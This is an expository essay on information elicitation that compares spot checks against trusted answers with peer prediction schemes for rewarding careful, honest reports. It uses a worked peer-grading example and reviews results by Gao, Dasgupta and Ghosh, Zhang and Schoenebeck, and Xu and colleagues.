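# Spot checks against trusted answers versus rewards for agreeing with peers

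## Two ways to reward honest reports

Information elicitation, a field between economics and computer science, studies how to obtain careful and honest judgements from people or AI systems when their reports are hard to verify. Common examples are restaurant reviews, image labelling and students grading each other's coursework. Two types of method are common. In a spot check, the organiser compares a randomly chosen report with a trusted answer, from an expert or another source with nothing to gain from the result, and rewards or penalises the reporter accordingly. In peer prediction, the organiser has no trusted answer and rewards each reporter by comparing their report with those of others. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats these as the two main ways to pay the human labellers whose judgements are used to train AI systems. It notes that without a suitable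 reward, a labeller may not bother to check whether a chatbot's answer is true or merely sounds authoritative.

Peer grading is the standard example, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, use it throughout. A teacher has several hundred essays and time to read a few of them, so she asks the students to grade one another's work as "good" or "bad" and gives them credit for doing it well. This can fail in two ways. A student may never read the essay and simply write down a grade. Or the student may read it, reach a view, and report something else, perhaps because the other graders seem likely to disagree. Much of the early theory dealt only with misreporting, since it had in mind people who already held an opinion, such as diners who had eaten the meal. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with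 Endogenous Proficiency*, observed that a grader is in a different position: she forms a judgement only because the task calls for one, so the reward has to make reading worthwhile as well as honesty. (The theory mostly sets aside outside motives, such as a wish to help a friend.)

A reporter's signal is what she observes about an item. Here it is the verdict a student reaches after reading an essay, which takes effort. Throughout the discussion, suppose that 60% of the essays are good and the rest bad. Anyone who reads an essay carefully, student or teaching assistant, reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, and different readers make their mistakes independently. The reward at stake on each essay is R, and the effort of reading one is as bad for a student as losing 0.06R. Students care only about their average payoff.

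Two careful readers of the same essay agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A careful reader calls 80% of the good essays "good" and mistakenly calls 20% of the bad ones "good", so 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 of all careful readers' verdicts are "good".

Comparison of any kind can work because a student's own verdict is the best available guess at another careful reader's. Both readers say "good" on 40% of essays and both say "bad" on 28%. A student who judges an essay good can therefore expect another careful reader to agree with probability 0.40/0.56, or about 0.71. If the student judges it bad, the probability of agreement is 0.28/0.44, or about 0.64.

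### Checking against a trusted answer

The teacher first announces the rule and the checking rate, which is the probability that she will check any given report. The students then grade the essays without knowing which reports she will check. She then picks some reports at random and has an assistant read the corresponding essays and supply the trusted answers. A student receives R for a checked report that matches the assistant's verdict and nothing for one that doesn't. For each unchecked report, the student receives a fixed amount regardless of its content. Gao and colleagues call this last feature peer-insensitive because no student's reward depends on what another student wrote.

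The trusted answer can be wrong, as long as the assistant has no reason to distort the verdict and the verdict tends to match the quality of the essay. In the example, the assistant errs on one essay in five, and a careful student will lose the reward on 32% of checks because the student or the assistant made an honest mistake.

When the teacher checks a report, a student who read the essay and reported honestly matches the assistant 68% of the time. This earns 0.68R on average, or 0.62R after subtracting the effort of reading. A student who wrote "good" without reading matches 56% of the time, because that is how often a careful assistant says "good", and earns 0.56R on average with no effort. A student who read the essay and reported the opposite verdict matches only 32% of the time. So when reports are checked, students do better by reading than by guessing, and once they have read, they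 do better by reporting honestly than by lying. Because this advantage arises only when the teacher checks, the checking rate has to be high enough for the average gain to cover the effort of reading.

If the chance of a spot check is high enough, careful and honest grading is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a student's best choice whatever her classmates do, so she doesn't need to guess how diligent they are.

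### Paying for agreement

Suppose next that no assistant is available. The simplest peer prediction scheme is output agreement, in which the teacher gives two students the same essay and pays each R if their grades match. If both read and report honestly, they match 68% of the time, and each keeps 0.62R after the cost of reading. Honest reading is a Nash equilibrium here, meaning that neither student can gain by changing only her own choice. For example, a student who stops reading and always writes "good", while her partner continues to read, matches on 56% of essays and so earns 0.56R.

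Honest grading is not the only equilibrium. If everyone writes "good" on every essay, every pair matches, so each student earns the full R without opening an essay, and the teacher learns nothing from the grades. No student has a reason to deviate, because one who read carefully and reported honestly would match her partner only 56% of the time and would also spend effort on reading. An equilibrium in which people collect rewards without examining the items is called uninformative. This one also Pareto-dominates honest grading, which means that it leaves every participant at least as well off and somebody better off. Here, every student gets R instead of 0.62R.

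Output agreement can also reward dishonest reports from students who do read the essays. Suppose instead that 90% of the essays in the example are good. A student who judges one to be bad should still expect a careful partner to say "good" about 62% of the time, because good essays are so common. To maximise her chance of a match, she must report "good" despite her own judgement.

Peer prediction proper began with this second difficulty. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) dealt with online ratings, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied. It proposed that the organiser work out what a buyer's report implies about the probable report of another buyer, and reward the first buyer for the accuracy of that forecast rather than for a match. The forecast is scored with a proper scoring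 rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by giving her true probabilities. In the paper's worked example, a dissatisfied buyer thinks there is a 54% chance that the next one will be satisfied, so a reward for matching alone would tempt her to lie. Under the paper's logarithmic rule, her expected score is −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. Miller and colleagues added in a footnote that an organiser who could verify quality independently would have an easier task, and could simply pay raters for predicting the organiser's own information.

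The method is demanding because the organiser must know beforehand how often buyers' experiences coincide. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), researchers have since relaxed this requirement in two ways, by asking participants to supply the missing information or by comparing reports across many separate tasks. Honesty also need not be the most profitable equilibrium. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite an earlier proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that with two reporters, one task and two possible verdicts, any scheme that collects only the verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. With a single essay, the teacher therefore cannot avoid the problem by adjusting the payments.

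### Subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway

With several essays she can. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed to reward two students for matching on the same essay and to subtract the matching one would expect between their reports on different essays. This is corrected agreement. In its smallest version, which Shnayder and colleagues set out in detail, it needs three essays:

1. Both students grade essay A. The first student also grades essay B, and the second also grades essay C.
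2. If their two grades for A match, each receives R.
3. The teacher then compares the first student's grade for B with the second student's grade for C. If these match, she deducts R from both.

The students must not know which essay is used for which purpose. Since B and C are unrelated, a match between their grades can reflect only the two graders' general habits, such as a tendency to say "good".

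If both students always write "good", they match on A and receive R, but they also match across B and C and lose R, so their score is exactly zero. Random grading also earns zero on average, even when a student says "good" with the right frequency, because grades unrelated to the essays match as often across different essays as on the same one. Two careful readers match on A with probability 0.68. Across B and C they match when both say "good" or both say "bad", with probability 0.56 × 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.5072. The difference is 0.1728, so careful students earn about 0.173R on average, or about 0.113R after subtracting the effort of reading.

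The table gives a student's average payoff under each scheme, net of the cost of reading and as a share of R.

| The student | The partner | Spot check, when one takes place | Output agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads and is honest | reads and is honest | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.113 |
| always says "good" | reads and is honest | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| reads and is honest | always says "good" | 0.62 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
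| always says "good" | always says "good" | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two equilibria, so honest reading now Pareto-dominates universal "good", but the uninformative equilibrium remains. A student whose partner always says "good" earns nothing by reading and is 0.06R worse off for the effort, so once a class has settled into grading without reading, no single student has a reason to start. Gao and colleagues stress that every peer prediction scheme has equilibria of this sort, because a report can be rewarded for accuracy only if someone else's report is also informative. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, for two-valued verdicts, no equilibrium gives any student a higher payoff than the one in which all students make the effort and tell the truth, even if they differ in ability or vary their behaviour from one task to the next.

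The reward depends on how much the essays vary in quality. If readers are right with probability a, and a share g of the essays is good, the average reward for careful work is 2(2a − 1)²g(1 − g) times R. With 90% of the essays good, this falls to about 0.065R, barely enough to make up for the effort of reading, and it approaches zero as the essays become uniform in quality. The teacher can raise R to compensate. She can also add R to every payment so that no student owes anything, without changing the incentives.

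With finer grades, students can gain by coordinating on inaccurate reports. On a scale from one to five, a student who thinks an essay deserves a one will expect her partner to say one or two. If only exact matches are rewarded, both can gain by agreeing to write "one" whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses to see how often this problem arises. It is ruled out when each grade makes every other grade less likely from a second grader. That condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Their correlated agreement mechanism counts two grades as matching whenever they occur together more often than chance would produce, whether or not they are identical. Honest reporting then earns at least as high a score as any other joint behaviour, and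 reports that ignore the essays still score zero.

But even a two-valued verdict usually starts from a more graded impression. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models students who form a numerical impression of an essay and say "good" when it exceeds a threshold set by the teacher. In its example, the average impression is 0 and the threshold is 0.1. A student with an impression of 0.11 ought to say "good", but she thinks there is only a 48% chance that her partner's impression is above the threshold, so under output agreement she does better to say "bad". Once students like her do so, the effective threshold rises, the next group faces the same calculation, and the class drifts towards calling everything bad without any collusion. Frongillo and colleagues found that corrected agreement improves on this by making the uninformative extremes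 unstable, given some regularity in how impressions vary. But in many cases only one intermediate threshold survives, and the teacher cannot choose it.

The zero score also protects her only against grades that have nothing to do with the essays. Students who all graded by length, for example, would match more often on the same essay than across different ones, so they would score above zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort" at the scale that good incentives would require. Gao and colleagues, who did allow for shortcuts like grading by length, favored random checks.

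## Why occasional checks can beat agreement with peers

Under corrected agreement, students may well earn more if they all grade essays by length than if they read them. Gao and colleagues based their case for spot checks on this possibility, arguing that no payment rule based only on the students' reports can rule it out. They then showed that a teacher whose assistant checks some of the essays may need less of the assistant's time if she stops paying students for agreeing with one another.

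### What a glance reveals

In earlier models, a grader usually had only one piece of information about each essay, the verdict she would reach by reading it. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof that no equilibrium gives graders a higher reward than honest grading depends on this assumption. But a student who only glances at an essay can see how long it is, how neatly it is formatted and whether it is full of grammatical mistakes. Similarly, a restaurant reviewer can comment on the decor without eating, and a film reviewer can watch only the trailer.

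Gao and colleagues therefore let each student choose between two signals. The high-quality signal is the student's verdict after reading the essay carefully, which takes effort. The low-quality signal is one that every student can see without effort. They analyse the extreme case in which all students see the same low-quality signal and it is unrelated to the essay's quality. They state that their results extend to low-quality signals that take some effort to observe or that partly track quality.

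Suppose half of the essays in the running example are long, and long essays are no better than short ones. If students write "good" on every long essay and "bad" on every short one, two of them always agree about the same essay and agree half the time across different essays. Corrected agreement therefore pays each of them R − 0.5R = 0.5R for no effort, while students who read carefully keep only about 0.113R.

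If a share q of the essays is long, grading by length earns 2q(1 − q)R. This is highest when the essays are split evenly between long and short, but it is more than honest readers keep whenever between 6% and 94% of the essays are long.

### Why reports alone cannot settle the matter

Gao and colleagues proved two theorems that give reason to doubt that a cleverer formula could repair corrected agreement. Both concern what they call universal schemes, which an organiser can run with any group of three or more people without knowing in advance how their signals are distributed. They considered it extremely unrealistic to expect an organiser to know this, and nearly all the published schemes they found were universal.

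They prove in Theorem 1 that for any universal scheme, there is some situation in which honest grading does not Pareto-dominate all other equilibria. Suppose that under some scheme, students could honestly report either of two features of an essay, X or Y, in equilibrium, and that reporting X gives every student at least as high a reward as reporting Y and gives someone a higher one. If the teacher wants to know Y, and X is something else the students can see, then reporting X Pareto-dominates honest grading. If the scheme has no such pair of features, the theorem follows immediately, because reporting the feature the teacher wants does not Pareto-dominate reporting any other feature.

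Theorem 2 accounts for the effort of grading and reaches a stronger conclusion: for any universal scheme, there is a situation in which some other equilibrium Pareto-dominates honest grading. The proof needs only a feature that is easier to judge than quality but has the same statistics. Suppose students can tell at a glance whether an essay sounds formal, and their impressions follow the same pattern as careful verdicts: they find 56% of the essays formal, and two students agree 68% of the time. A teacher who sees only the grades can't tell whether "good" means good or formal, so any rule that uses only the grades must pay the same on average in both cases. Under corrected agreement, that payment is about 0.173R. Students who judge formality keep all of it, while those who read carefully must subtract 0.06R for their effort.

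These are theorems about what can happen, and they leave open how often a real class has a feature of this kind. Whether honest grading pays best depends on what else the students can see, which the teacher does not control. Nor would it help her to know the statistics of careful reading beforehand, as Miller and colleagues' method requires, since reports about formality would fit those statistics equally well. (Gao and colleagues state the theorem only for universal schemes, but this part of the reasoning doesn't depend on universality.)

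An assistant's verdict tends to match the verdicts of students who read the essay for quality, but it matches judgements of formality no more often than chance. Checking students' verdicts against the assistant's therefore favours those who read for quality.

### Two ways to treat an unchecked report

Suppose, then, that the teacher checks each report with probability p. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of paying for the reports she leaves unchecked:

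- With checks alone, she pays a constant amount W for every unchecked report.
- With a hybrid, she pays for unchecked reports by peer prediction, for example by output agreement or corrected agreement.

Jurca and Faltings had proposed a hybrid in 2005, and Wright and Leyton-Brown had already used checks alone in a large course of their own. The hybrid looks more efficient because it uses the other students' grades as well as the assistant's, and because Gao and colleagues hold it to a lower standard. They require checks alone to make careful, honest grading a dominant strategy, but they require the hybrid only to make honest grading an equilibrium that Pareto-dominates the others.

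The comparison makes some further assumptions. The teacher wants to keep the checking rate low and doesn't mind how much reward she gives out, which is reasonable when the rewards are course credit, points or badges. She checks every report with the same probability, whatever grade it contains. Each student follows one strategy for all her essays, though she may randomise. A student who knew for certain that the teacher would check her report would rather read the essay than rely on a glance.

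### The rate that checks alone require

Careful work matches the assistant 68% of the time, and writing "good" without reading 56%. Measured in units of R, careful work is therefore the better choice if

0.68p + (1 − p)W − 0.06 ≥ 0.56p + (1 − p)W.

The constant payment cancels, leaving 0.12p ≥ 0.06, or p ≥ 0.50, so the teacher has to check at least half of the reports. If she checks exactly half, a student is indifferent between reading a report and writing "good" without reading it. If she checks more, the student strictly prefers to read. Careful grading is a dominant strategy because the calculation doesn't depend on what classmates do.

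This is Gao and colleagues' Lemma 1: the checking rate, multiplied by the advantage that careful work has when a check takes place, must cover the cost of effort. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, turned the lemma into a formula for two-valued grades. Take the probability that two careful readers both give the rarer verdict, and subtract the probability that the first gives the commoner verdict and the second the rarer one. Here this is 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12. Dividing the ratio of effort to reward, 0.06, by this number gives 0.50 again. The number of students makes no difference. If the effort of reading were worth more than 0.12R, even checking every report would not be enough, and the teacher would have to raise the reward. (Zarkoob and colleagues went on to show that she can save some of the assistant's time by letting the checking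 rate depend on the grade reported.)

If students can easily observe a feature that partly tracks quality, the teacher has to check more often. Suppose longer essays tend to be better, and a student who grades by length matches the assistant 60% of the time. The advantage of reading then falls to 0.08R per check, and the required checking rate rises to 0.75. If grading by length matched the assistant more than 62% of the time, no checking rate would persuade a student to read. The last premise above rules out this case. If length revealed quality perfectly, the teacher would have no reason to want students to read the essays.

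### The rate that a hybrid requires

Now suppose the teacher rewards unchecked reports by output agreement. If the whole class writes "good" on everything, each student matches the assistant on 56% of checked reports and matches her classmates on all the others, so she earns 0.56p + (1 − p). For honest grading to Pareto-dominate every other equilibrium, the teacher must either make the all-"good" equilibrium less rewarding than honest grading or raise the checking rate until it is no longer an equilibrium.

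Honest readers match each other as often as they match the assistant, so they keep 0.68 − 0.06 = 0.62 whatever the checking rate. Universal "good" becomes no more attractive than honest grading when

0.62 ≥ 0.56p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to 0.44p ≥ 0.38, or p ≥ 0.864.

To remove the equilibrium altogether, the teacher must give a single student a reason to start reading while everyone else still writes "good". That student would match the assistant 68% of the time on checked reports but would match her classmates on only 56% of unchecked ones. She gains by reading if

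0.68p + 0.56(1 − p) − 0.06 ≥ 0.56p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to 0.56p ≥ 0.50, or p ≥ 0.893.

The hybrid therefore needs a checking rate of at least about 0.86, compared with 0.50 for checks alone. If the class submitted 300 essays, and the assistant could check all of an essay's graders by reading it once, the assistant would read about 260 essays under the hybrid and 150 under checks alone. The hybrid might need a higher rate than this, because another equilibrium could require more checking.

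The reason is easier to see with the benefit of checking on the left of each inequality and everything that works against it on the right:

- Checks alone: 0.12p ≥ 0.06.
- Hybrid, making universal "good" pay no more than honest grading: 0.12p ≥ 0.06 + 0.32(1 − p).
- Hybrid, removing universal "good" as an equilibrium: 0.12p ≥ 0.06 + 0.44(1 − p).

With checks alone, the threat of a check only has to outweigh the effort of reading. Under the hybrid, it also has to outweigh the reward students get for agreeing with each other without reading. A class gains 0.32 in agreement when everyone writes "good" instead of reading honestly, and a student who starts reading while the others still write "good" loses 0.44.

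Gao and colleagues' general proof has the same structure. It assumes that, if reading were free and the teacher made no checks, students would still have an equilibrium in which everyone follows the best strategy available without reading, and that this equilibrium would pay them at least as well as honest grading. The first assumption means that a lone reader cannot earn more from her peers by deviating, so the extra term for removing the equilibrium is zero or positive, which gives Lemma 2. She may prefer to misreport her verdict, but honesty earns the most from a check, so misreporting cannot bring the required rate below that of checks alone. The second assumption means that the extra term for outranking the equilibrium is also zero or positive, which gives Lemma 3. The teacher has to either remove or outrank the equilibrium, and neither is possible at a lower rate than checks alone require,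 which is Theorem 3.

Raising R helps the hybrid much less than it helps checks alone. If R were so large that the effort of reading hardly mattered, the rate needed with checks alone would fall towards zero. The hybrid would still need a rate of at least 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, because a larger R also increases the reward when everyone writes "good". The teacher could lower the hybrid's rate by rewarding peer agreement less than agreement with the assistant. As the peer reward shrinks to zero, leaving only checks, the rate falls to 0.50.

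### The same comparison with corrected agreement

Corrected agreement gives no reward when everyone rates every essay "good", so students need a shared signal that is easy to see if they are to earn rewards without reading. Suppose, as before, that half of the essays are long and that length is unrelated to quality.

For this part of the argument Gao and colleagues apply the correction to the checks as well. A student gains R if her grade matches the assistant's on the checked essay, and loses R if her grade for another essay matches the assistant's verdict on some different essay that the teacher has also checked. Careful work earns 0.1728R on average from such a check. Grading by length earns zero, as does writing "good" every time. With checks alone the condition is

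0.1728p ≥ 0.06, so p ≥ 0.347.

Under the hybrid, a class that grades by length earns nothing from checks and 0.5R from every unchecked report. Honest readers keep 0.1128R whether or not the teacher checks, so honest grading pays at least as well if

0.1128 ≥ 0.5(1 − p), so p ≥ 0.774.

A student who starts reading while the rest still grade by length earns 0.1728 from a check and, on average, nothing from her peers, because her verdicts have no connection with the length of the essays. She gains by reading if

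0.1728p − 0.06 ≥ 0.5(1 − p), so p ≥ 0.832.

| What the teacher achieves | Rewards for matching | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Checks alone: careful grading is a dominant strategy | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Hybrid: careful grading pays at least as well as the equilibrium without reading | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Hybrid: the equilibrium without reading disappears | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The rates in the last column are lower partly because a corrected check raises the stakes, since a student can lose R as well as win it. The relevant comparison is within each column.

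Without length or a similar shared signal, the result for corrected agreement would reverse. By Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem, honest grading would already be the equilibrium with the highest reward, so the hybrid would meet its standard at a checking rate of zero. Theorem 3 would not apply, because its assumption about how well students can do without reading would be false. The argument about corrected agreement therefore depends entirely on a shared signal that takes little effort to observe, whereas the argument about output agreement works without one.

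### Which schemes the result covers

Gao and colleagues confirmed that every universal scheme they knew of satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 3 if students have a low-effort signal that makes every grade equally common. They considered this condition barely restrictive, because students can make such a signal from anything they all see, for instance by writing "good" whenever the title has an even number of letters.

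Their Corollary 1 deals with schemes that collect only grades. These include output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's corrected agreement, the version by Shnayder and colleagues for finer grades, and a scheme by Vijay Kamble and colleagues that pays more for a match on a verdict that graders rarely agree on. With many essays, the students in the example would each earn about 1.16 units under that last scheme by grading honestly and 1.41 by grading according to length.

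The comparison is closest for the Peer Truth Serum, a scheme by Faltings and colleagues that divides the reward for a match by the frequency of the matching grade. Students who all follow the low-effort signal give the same grade, so they always match. Honest readers match less often but receive more for each match, and the two effects cancel exactly. The extra term in Lemma 3 is then zero, so the proof shows that this hybrid needs at least as much checking as checks alone, but not that it needs more. Zarkoob and colleagues, summarising the earlier work, wrote that schemes based on peer prediction need strictly more checking, which is a slightly stronger claim than Theorem 3 establishes.

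The corollary also covers a 2015 scheme by Goran Radanovic and Faltings, which pays nothing unless a sample of reports contains every possible grade at least twice. The 2016 proof is inconsistent about this scheme. In one step, students who follow the low-effort signal never produce such a sample and so earn nothing, but in a later step they earn the maximum reward. The error looks fixable, because when there are many essays and the low-effort signal varies among them, the sample will almost always contain every grade at least twice, and following the signal does earn close to the maximum.

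Corollary 2 covers schemes that ask each student to forecast her classmates' grades as well as give her own. Most of these are variants of the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004. The organiser scores the forecasts with a proper scoring rule. Students who all grade by length can predict each other's grades with certainty, so their forecasts get the highest possible score, while honest readers know that they will disagree on about a third of the essays. The corollary requires the scoring rule to be symmetric, as the standard rules are, which means that a confident forecast that comes true gets the same score whichever grade it predicted.

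Some schemes fall outside both corollaries, including Miller and colleagues' original method, which isn't universal, and Prelec's own version, which guarantees an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many participants. Luca de Alfaro and colleagues had independently proposed a scheme that combines peer prediction with trusted answers and is universal but doesn't treat students alike. It arranges students in layers, checks only the top layer against trusted answers, and rewards each lower layer through peer prediction. Honest grading is the only equilibrium if students in the top layer have enough reason to be careful and everyone knows which layer they are in.

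### Unequal standards, and a new title

The gap between the two designs is larger than their checking rates suggest, because the designs meet different standards. With checks alone, a rate just above 0.50 makes reading worthwhile even for a student who believes that everyone else in the class is writing "good". With a hybrid that uses output agreement and a checking rate of 0.87, honest grading would be better for the whole class, but a student whose classmates have settled on "good" still loses by being the first to read. The hybrid would need a rate of at least 0.893 to make careful grading a dominant strategy.

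A teacher could set a lower standard for the hybrid and ask only that honest grading be an equilibrium. In the essay example, both output agreement and corrected agreement meet that standard with no checks. The theorem concerns how much checking is needed to make honest grading the equilibrium that rewards students most. Checks alone do better by this standard because a teacher who rewards agreement has to make honest grading more rewarding than agreeing on something else.

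The paper's original subtitle was "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". The version published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, dropped the subtitle and moved peer prediction into the main title as one of the methods. The unchanged abstract still claimed that the simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees with less access to ground truth than a large set of peer prediction schemes. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) repeated the claim in a short conference version under the new title. Xu and colleagues, who cite the 2016 and 2019 versions together, still objected to the old wording, writing that their own results refute it "or at least qualify" it.

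## What that result assumes, and when peers are worth paying for

Gao and colleagues' theorem seemed to imply that spot checks would always beat peer prediction. But in *High-Effort Crowds*, Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) simulated crowd workers and found that peer prediction could compete with checking 20% of the tasks, as long as the workers were trying reasonably hard. Xu and colleagues traced the contradiction to three premises of the theorem: students who make no effort all see the same thing, the reward for each essay has a fixed size, and rewards add up essay by essay.

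### Lazy students who see different things

The case against corrected agreement assumes that students who skip an essay grade it using a shared signal. If they grade it at random instead, they earn nothing, and honest reading earns the most even without spot checks.

In real classes, students who haven't read an essay probably fall between guessing at random and agreeing perfectly. Let m be the probability that two of them give the essay the same grade. Suppose they say "good" half the time, so their grades for different essays match half the time. Corrected agreement then pays them (m − 0.5)R. Careful readers keep 0.1128R, so not reading pays more only if m is above about 0.61.

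Students can pass that threshold without agreeing very closely. If each student glances at an essay and grades it on a rough impression of its length, and that impression is right with probability b, two students give the same grade with probability b² + (1 − b)², which exceeds 0.61 once b is above 0.74.

Above the threshold the teacher needs some checks, but not always as many as she would without peer rewards. If length is unrelated to quality, students who grade by length earn nothing from a corrected check, so honest reading pays at least as well as grading by length when 0.1128 ≥ (1 − p)(m − 0.5). With m at 0.64, a checking rate of 0.19 is enough, compared with 0.35 for checks alone. The two rates become equal when m is about 0.67, where lazy students earn as much as careful ones would if reading took no effort, and the theorem's assumption begins to hold. When m is lower, paying for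 agreement saves some of the assistant's time, at least by the standard that Gao and colleagues set for the hybrid. A class that already grades by length is harder to change. With m at 0.64, the teacher would have to check 64% of reports before a single student gained by starting to read.

Xu and colleagues also complain that the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. It applies only to peer schemes under which students would earn at least as much by being lazy as by reading honestly, even if reading took no effort, so it is unsurprising that these schemes don't reduce the number of checks needed. But output agreement is such a scheme in any class, and corrected agreement becomes one when students share a strong enough low-effort signal. Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort signals exist in many real settings, and that this could be a very strong criticism of peer prediction.

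### Paying for effort at the lowest cost

The assumption that the reward is fixed is easier to drop, but dropping it doesn't help peer prediction. As with output agreement, a larger reward R lowers the check rate required by spot checks alone much more than the rate required by the hybrid. With corrected agreement in a class that can grade by length, the hybrid requires a rate of at least 0.65 however large R is.

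Course credit is free to the teacher, but a company that hires crowd workers has a budget, and it usually can't fine anyone for a bad report, a constraint called limited liability. Zhang and Schoenebeck therefore looked for the smallest total payment that would make a given level of effort worthwhile for workers. In their setup, a scoring method, which may use spot checks or peer prediction, gives each worker a score, and a payment rule turns the scores into money.

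Their example shows why simple payment rules can be expensive. Full effort costs a worker $10 and earns her an average score of 10. If she cuts her effort by a tenth, she saves $1 and her average score falls only to 9.9. With bad luck she may score zero either way. A linear rule pays a fixed amount per point, and since 0.1 points must be worth $1 to her, that amount has to be $10. Her average wage is then $100, ten times the cost of her effort. The company could deduct $90 from everyone, but a worker who scored zero would owe it $90. (The paper deducts 9.9 points instead, which at $10 a point would leave an average wage of only $1.)

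A tournament avoids both problems. The company ranks the workers by score and pays a prize fixed in advance for each rank, so nobody owes anything and the total bill is known. Workers have a reason to make even small improvements, which may move them ahead of rivals with similar scores. If workers care only about their average earnings, the cheapest tournament gives all the prize money to the winner, unless that amount would be too small to cover everyone's effort. In that case, the company can split a larger sum equally among the top ranks. If workers dislike losses, the cheapest design pays many of them the cost of their effort and gives the winner a bonus.

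In Zhang and Schoenebeck's simulations, tournaments often cost little more than the effort itself, while linear payments cost far more. With one scoring method that had no lower limit on scores, linear payments were hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum. The proof of Gao and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to tournaments, because they don't add up rewards essay by essay.

### How well a score tracks effort

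The cost of a tournament depends on how reliably the scores respond to effort. Zhang and Schoenebeck call this sensitivity. Suppose everyone makes effort ξ, on a scale from zero to one. Let μ′(ξ) be the rate at which one worker's average score rises if she alone tries a little harder, and σ(ξ) the standard deviation of her score. Then

sensitivity = μ′(ξ) / σ(ξ).

They prove that if scores follow a normal distribution and a change in effort barely affects their spread, a more sensitive score never requires a larger total payment. This holds for any tournament that pays higher ranks at least as much as lower ones.

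Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with two workers competing for a single prize. The quality of a worker's output varies around her effort with a standard deviation of 1, and her score varies around that quality with a standard deviation of s. Effort e costs her e². The score's sensitivity is 1/√(1 + s²), and the prize that sustains effort ξ is 4ξ√(π(1 + s²)), as long as this covers both workers' costs. For an effort of 0.6, the prize must be about 4.25 if the score measures quality perfectly. If scoring errors reduce the sensitivity to one half, the prize doubles to 8.51.

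Noah Burrell and Grant Schoenebeck had earlier proposed a measure of fairness called measurement integrity. It is the expected correlation, across workers, between the scores and the true quality of the reports:

measurement integrity = E[corr(scores, qualities)].

If a company scores each worker by her accuracy on a random share X of her tasks, the correlation between that score and her accuracy on all her tasks is √X, so checking a quarter of the tasks gives a correlation of 0.5.

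Xu and colleagues proved that, with many workers and normally distributed scores and qualities, sensitivity and measurement integrity rise and fall together in a straight line. Either can therefore serve to compare peer prediction with spot checks. Their Spot Check Equivalence is the highest checking rate that a peer scheme can match:

SCE(M) = the largest X for which f(M) ≥ f(SC(X)).

Here M is the peer scheme, SC(X) is a spot-check scheme that checks a share X of tasks against the true answers, and f is either of the two measures. An equivalence of 1 means the peer scheme motivates effort as well as checking every task would, and an equivalence of 0 means it does no better than paying at random.

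In the essay example, suppose each student reads a share e of her essays and tosses a coin for the rest, and output agreement compares her grade for each essay with one classmate's. Reading an essay raises her chance of matching the assistant from 0.50 to 0.68, but raises her chance of matching the classmate by only 0.18e, since the classmate may have tossed a coin. But the teacher can compare classmates' grades for every essay, whereas the assistant can read only a few. The two methods are equally sensitive when the assistant checks about e² of the reports. If everyone reads everything, output agreement is as good as having the assistant check every report, because a careful classmate is as accurate as the assistant. If students read 60% of their essays, output agreement is as sensitive as having the assistant check about 35% of reports, and if they read 30%, about 9%.

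### What the simulation found

Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers and 500 tasks, with five workers on each task and 50 tasks per worker. They took the error rates from a dataset in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had classified the sentiment of tweets. Each task had four possible answers. A worker at full effort was right between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the true answer, and a worker at zero effort picked an answer at random. A tournament paid each worker in proportion to the number of rivals she beat.

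At an effort of 0.6, output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum both did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Correlated agreement, which extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's method to more than two answers, did slightly worse than checking 50%. Two schemes that pay for mutual information, a measure of how much one worker's answers reveal about another's, did about the same as correlated agreement. When workers made little effort, all of these schemes were equivalent to checking only a small share of the tasks, because each worker's score depended on comparisons with careless colleagues.

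Xu and colleagues also varied the number of tasks per worker from 5 to 50. This made no difference to output agreement or the Peer Truth Serum. Correlated agreement and the mutual-information schemes improved considerably with more tasks, because they have to estimate from the reports how often each pair of answers occurs together.

The percentages probably make peer prediction look better than it is. Xu and colleagues define a spot check so that a worker earns a point for each correct answer on a checked task and nothing for an unchecked one. Workers who happen to have more tasks checked therefore tend to score higher. Xu and colleagues write that the value given to unchecked tasks makes no difference, but that would be true only if every worker had the same number of checked tasks, which random selection doesn't ensure.

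The effect appears to be large. With the published error rates and an effort of 0.6, output agreement has a correlation of about 0.67 with true accuracy when each answer is compared with those of the four other workers. Spot checks scored by points reach the same correlation when a little over 60% of tasks are checked, which fits the simulation. If the company scored workers by their accuracy on checked tasks, it would need to check only about 45%. A scheme equivalent to checking half the tasks under the points rule would be equivalent to checking roughly 30% under this accuracy rule. However, the comparison also favors spot checks in one way, because the simulated checks use perfect answers. Checks would be less sensitive if the expert sometimes erred.

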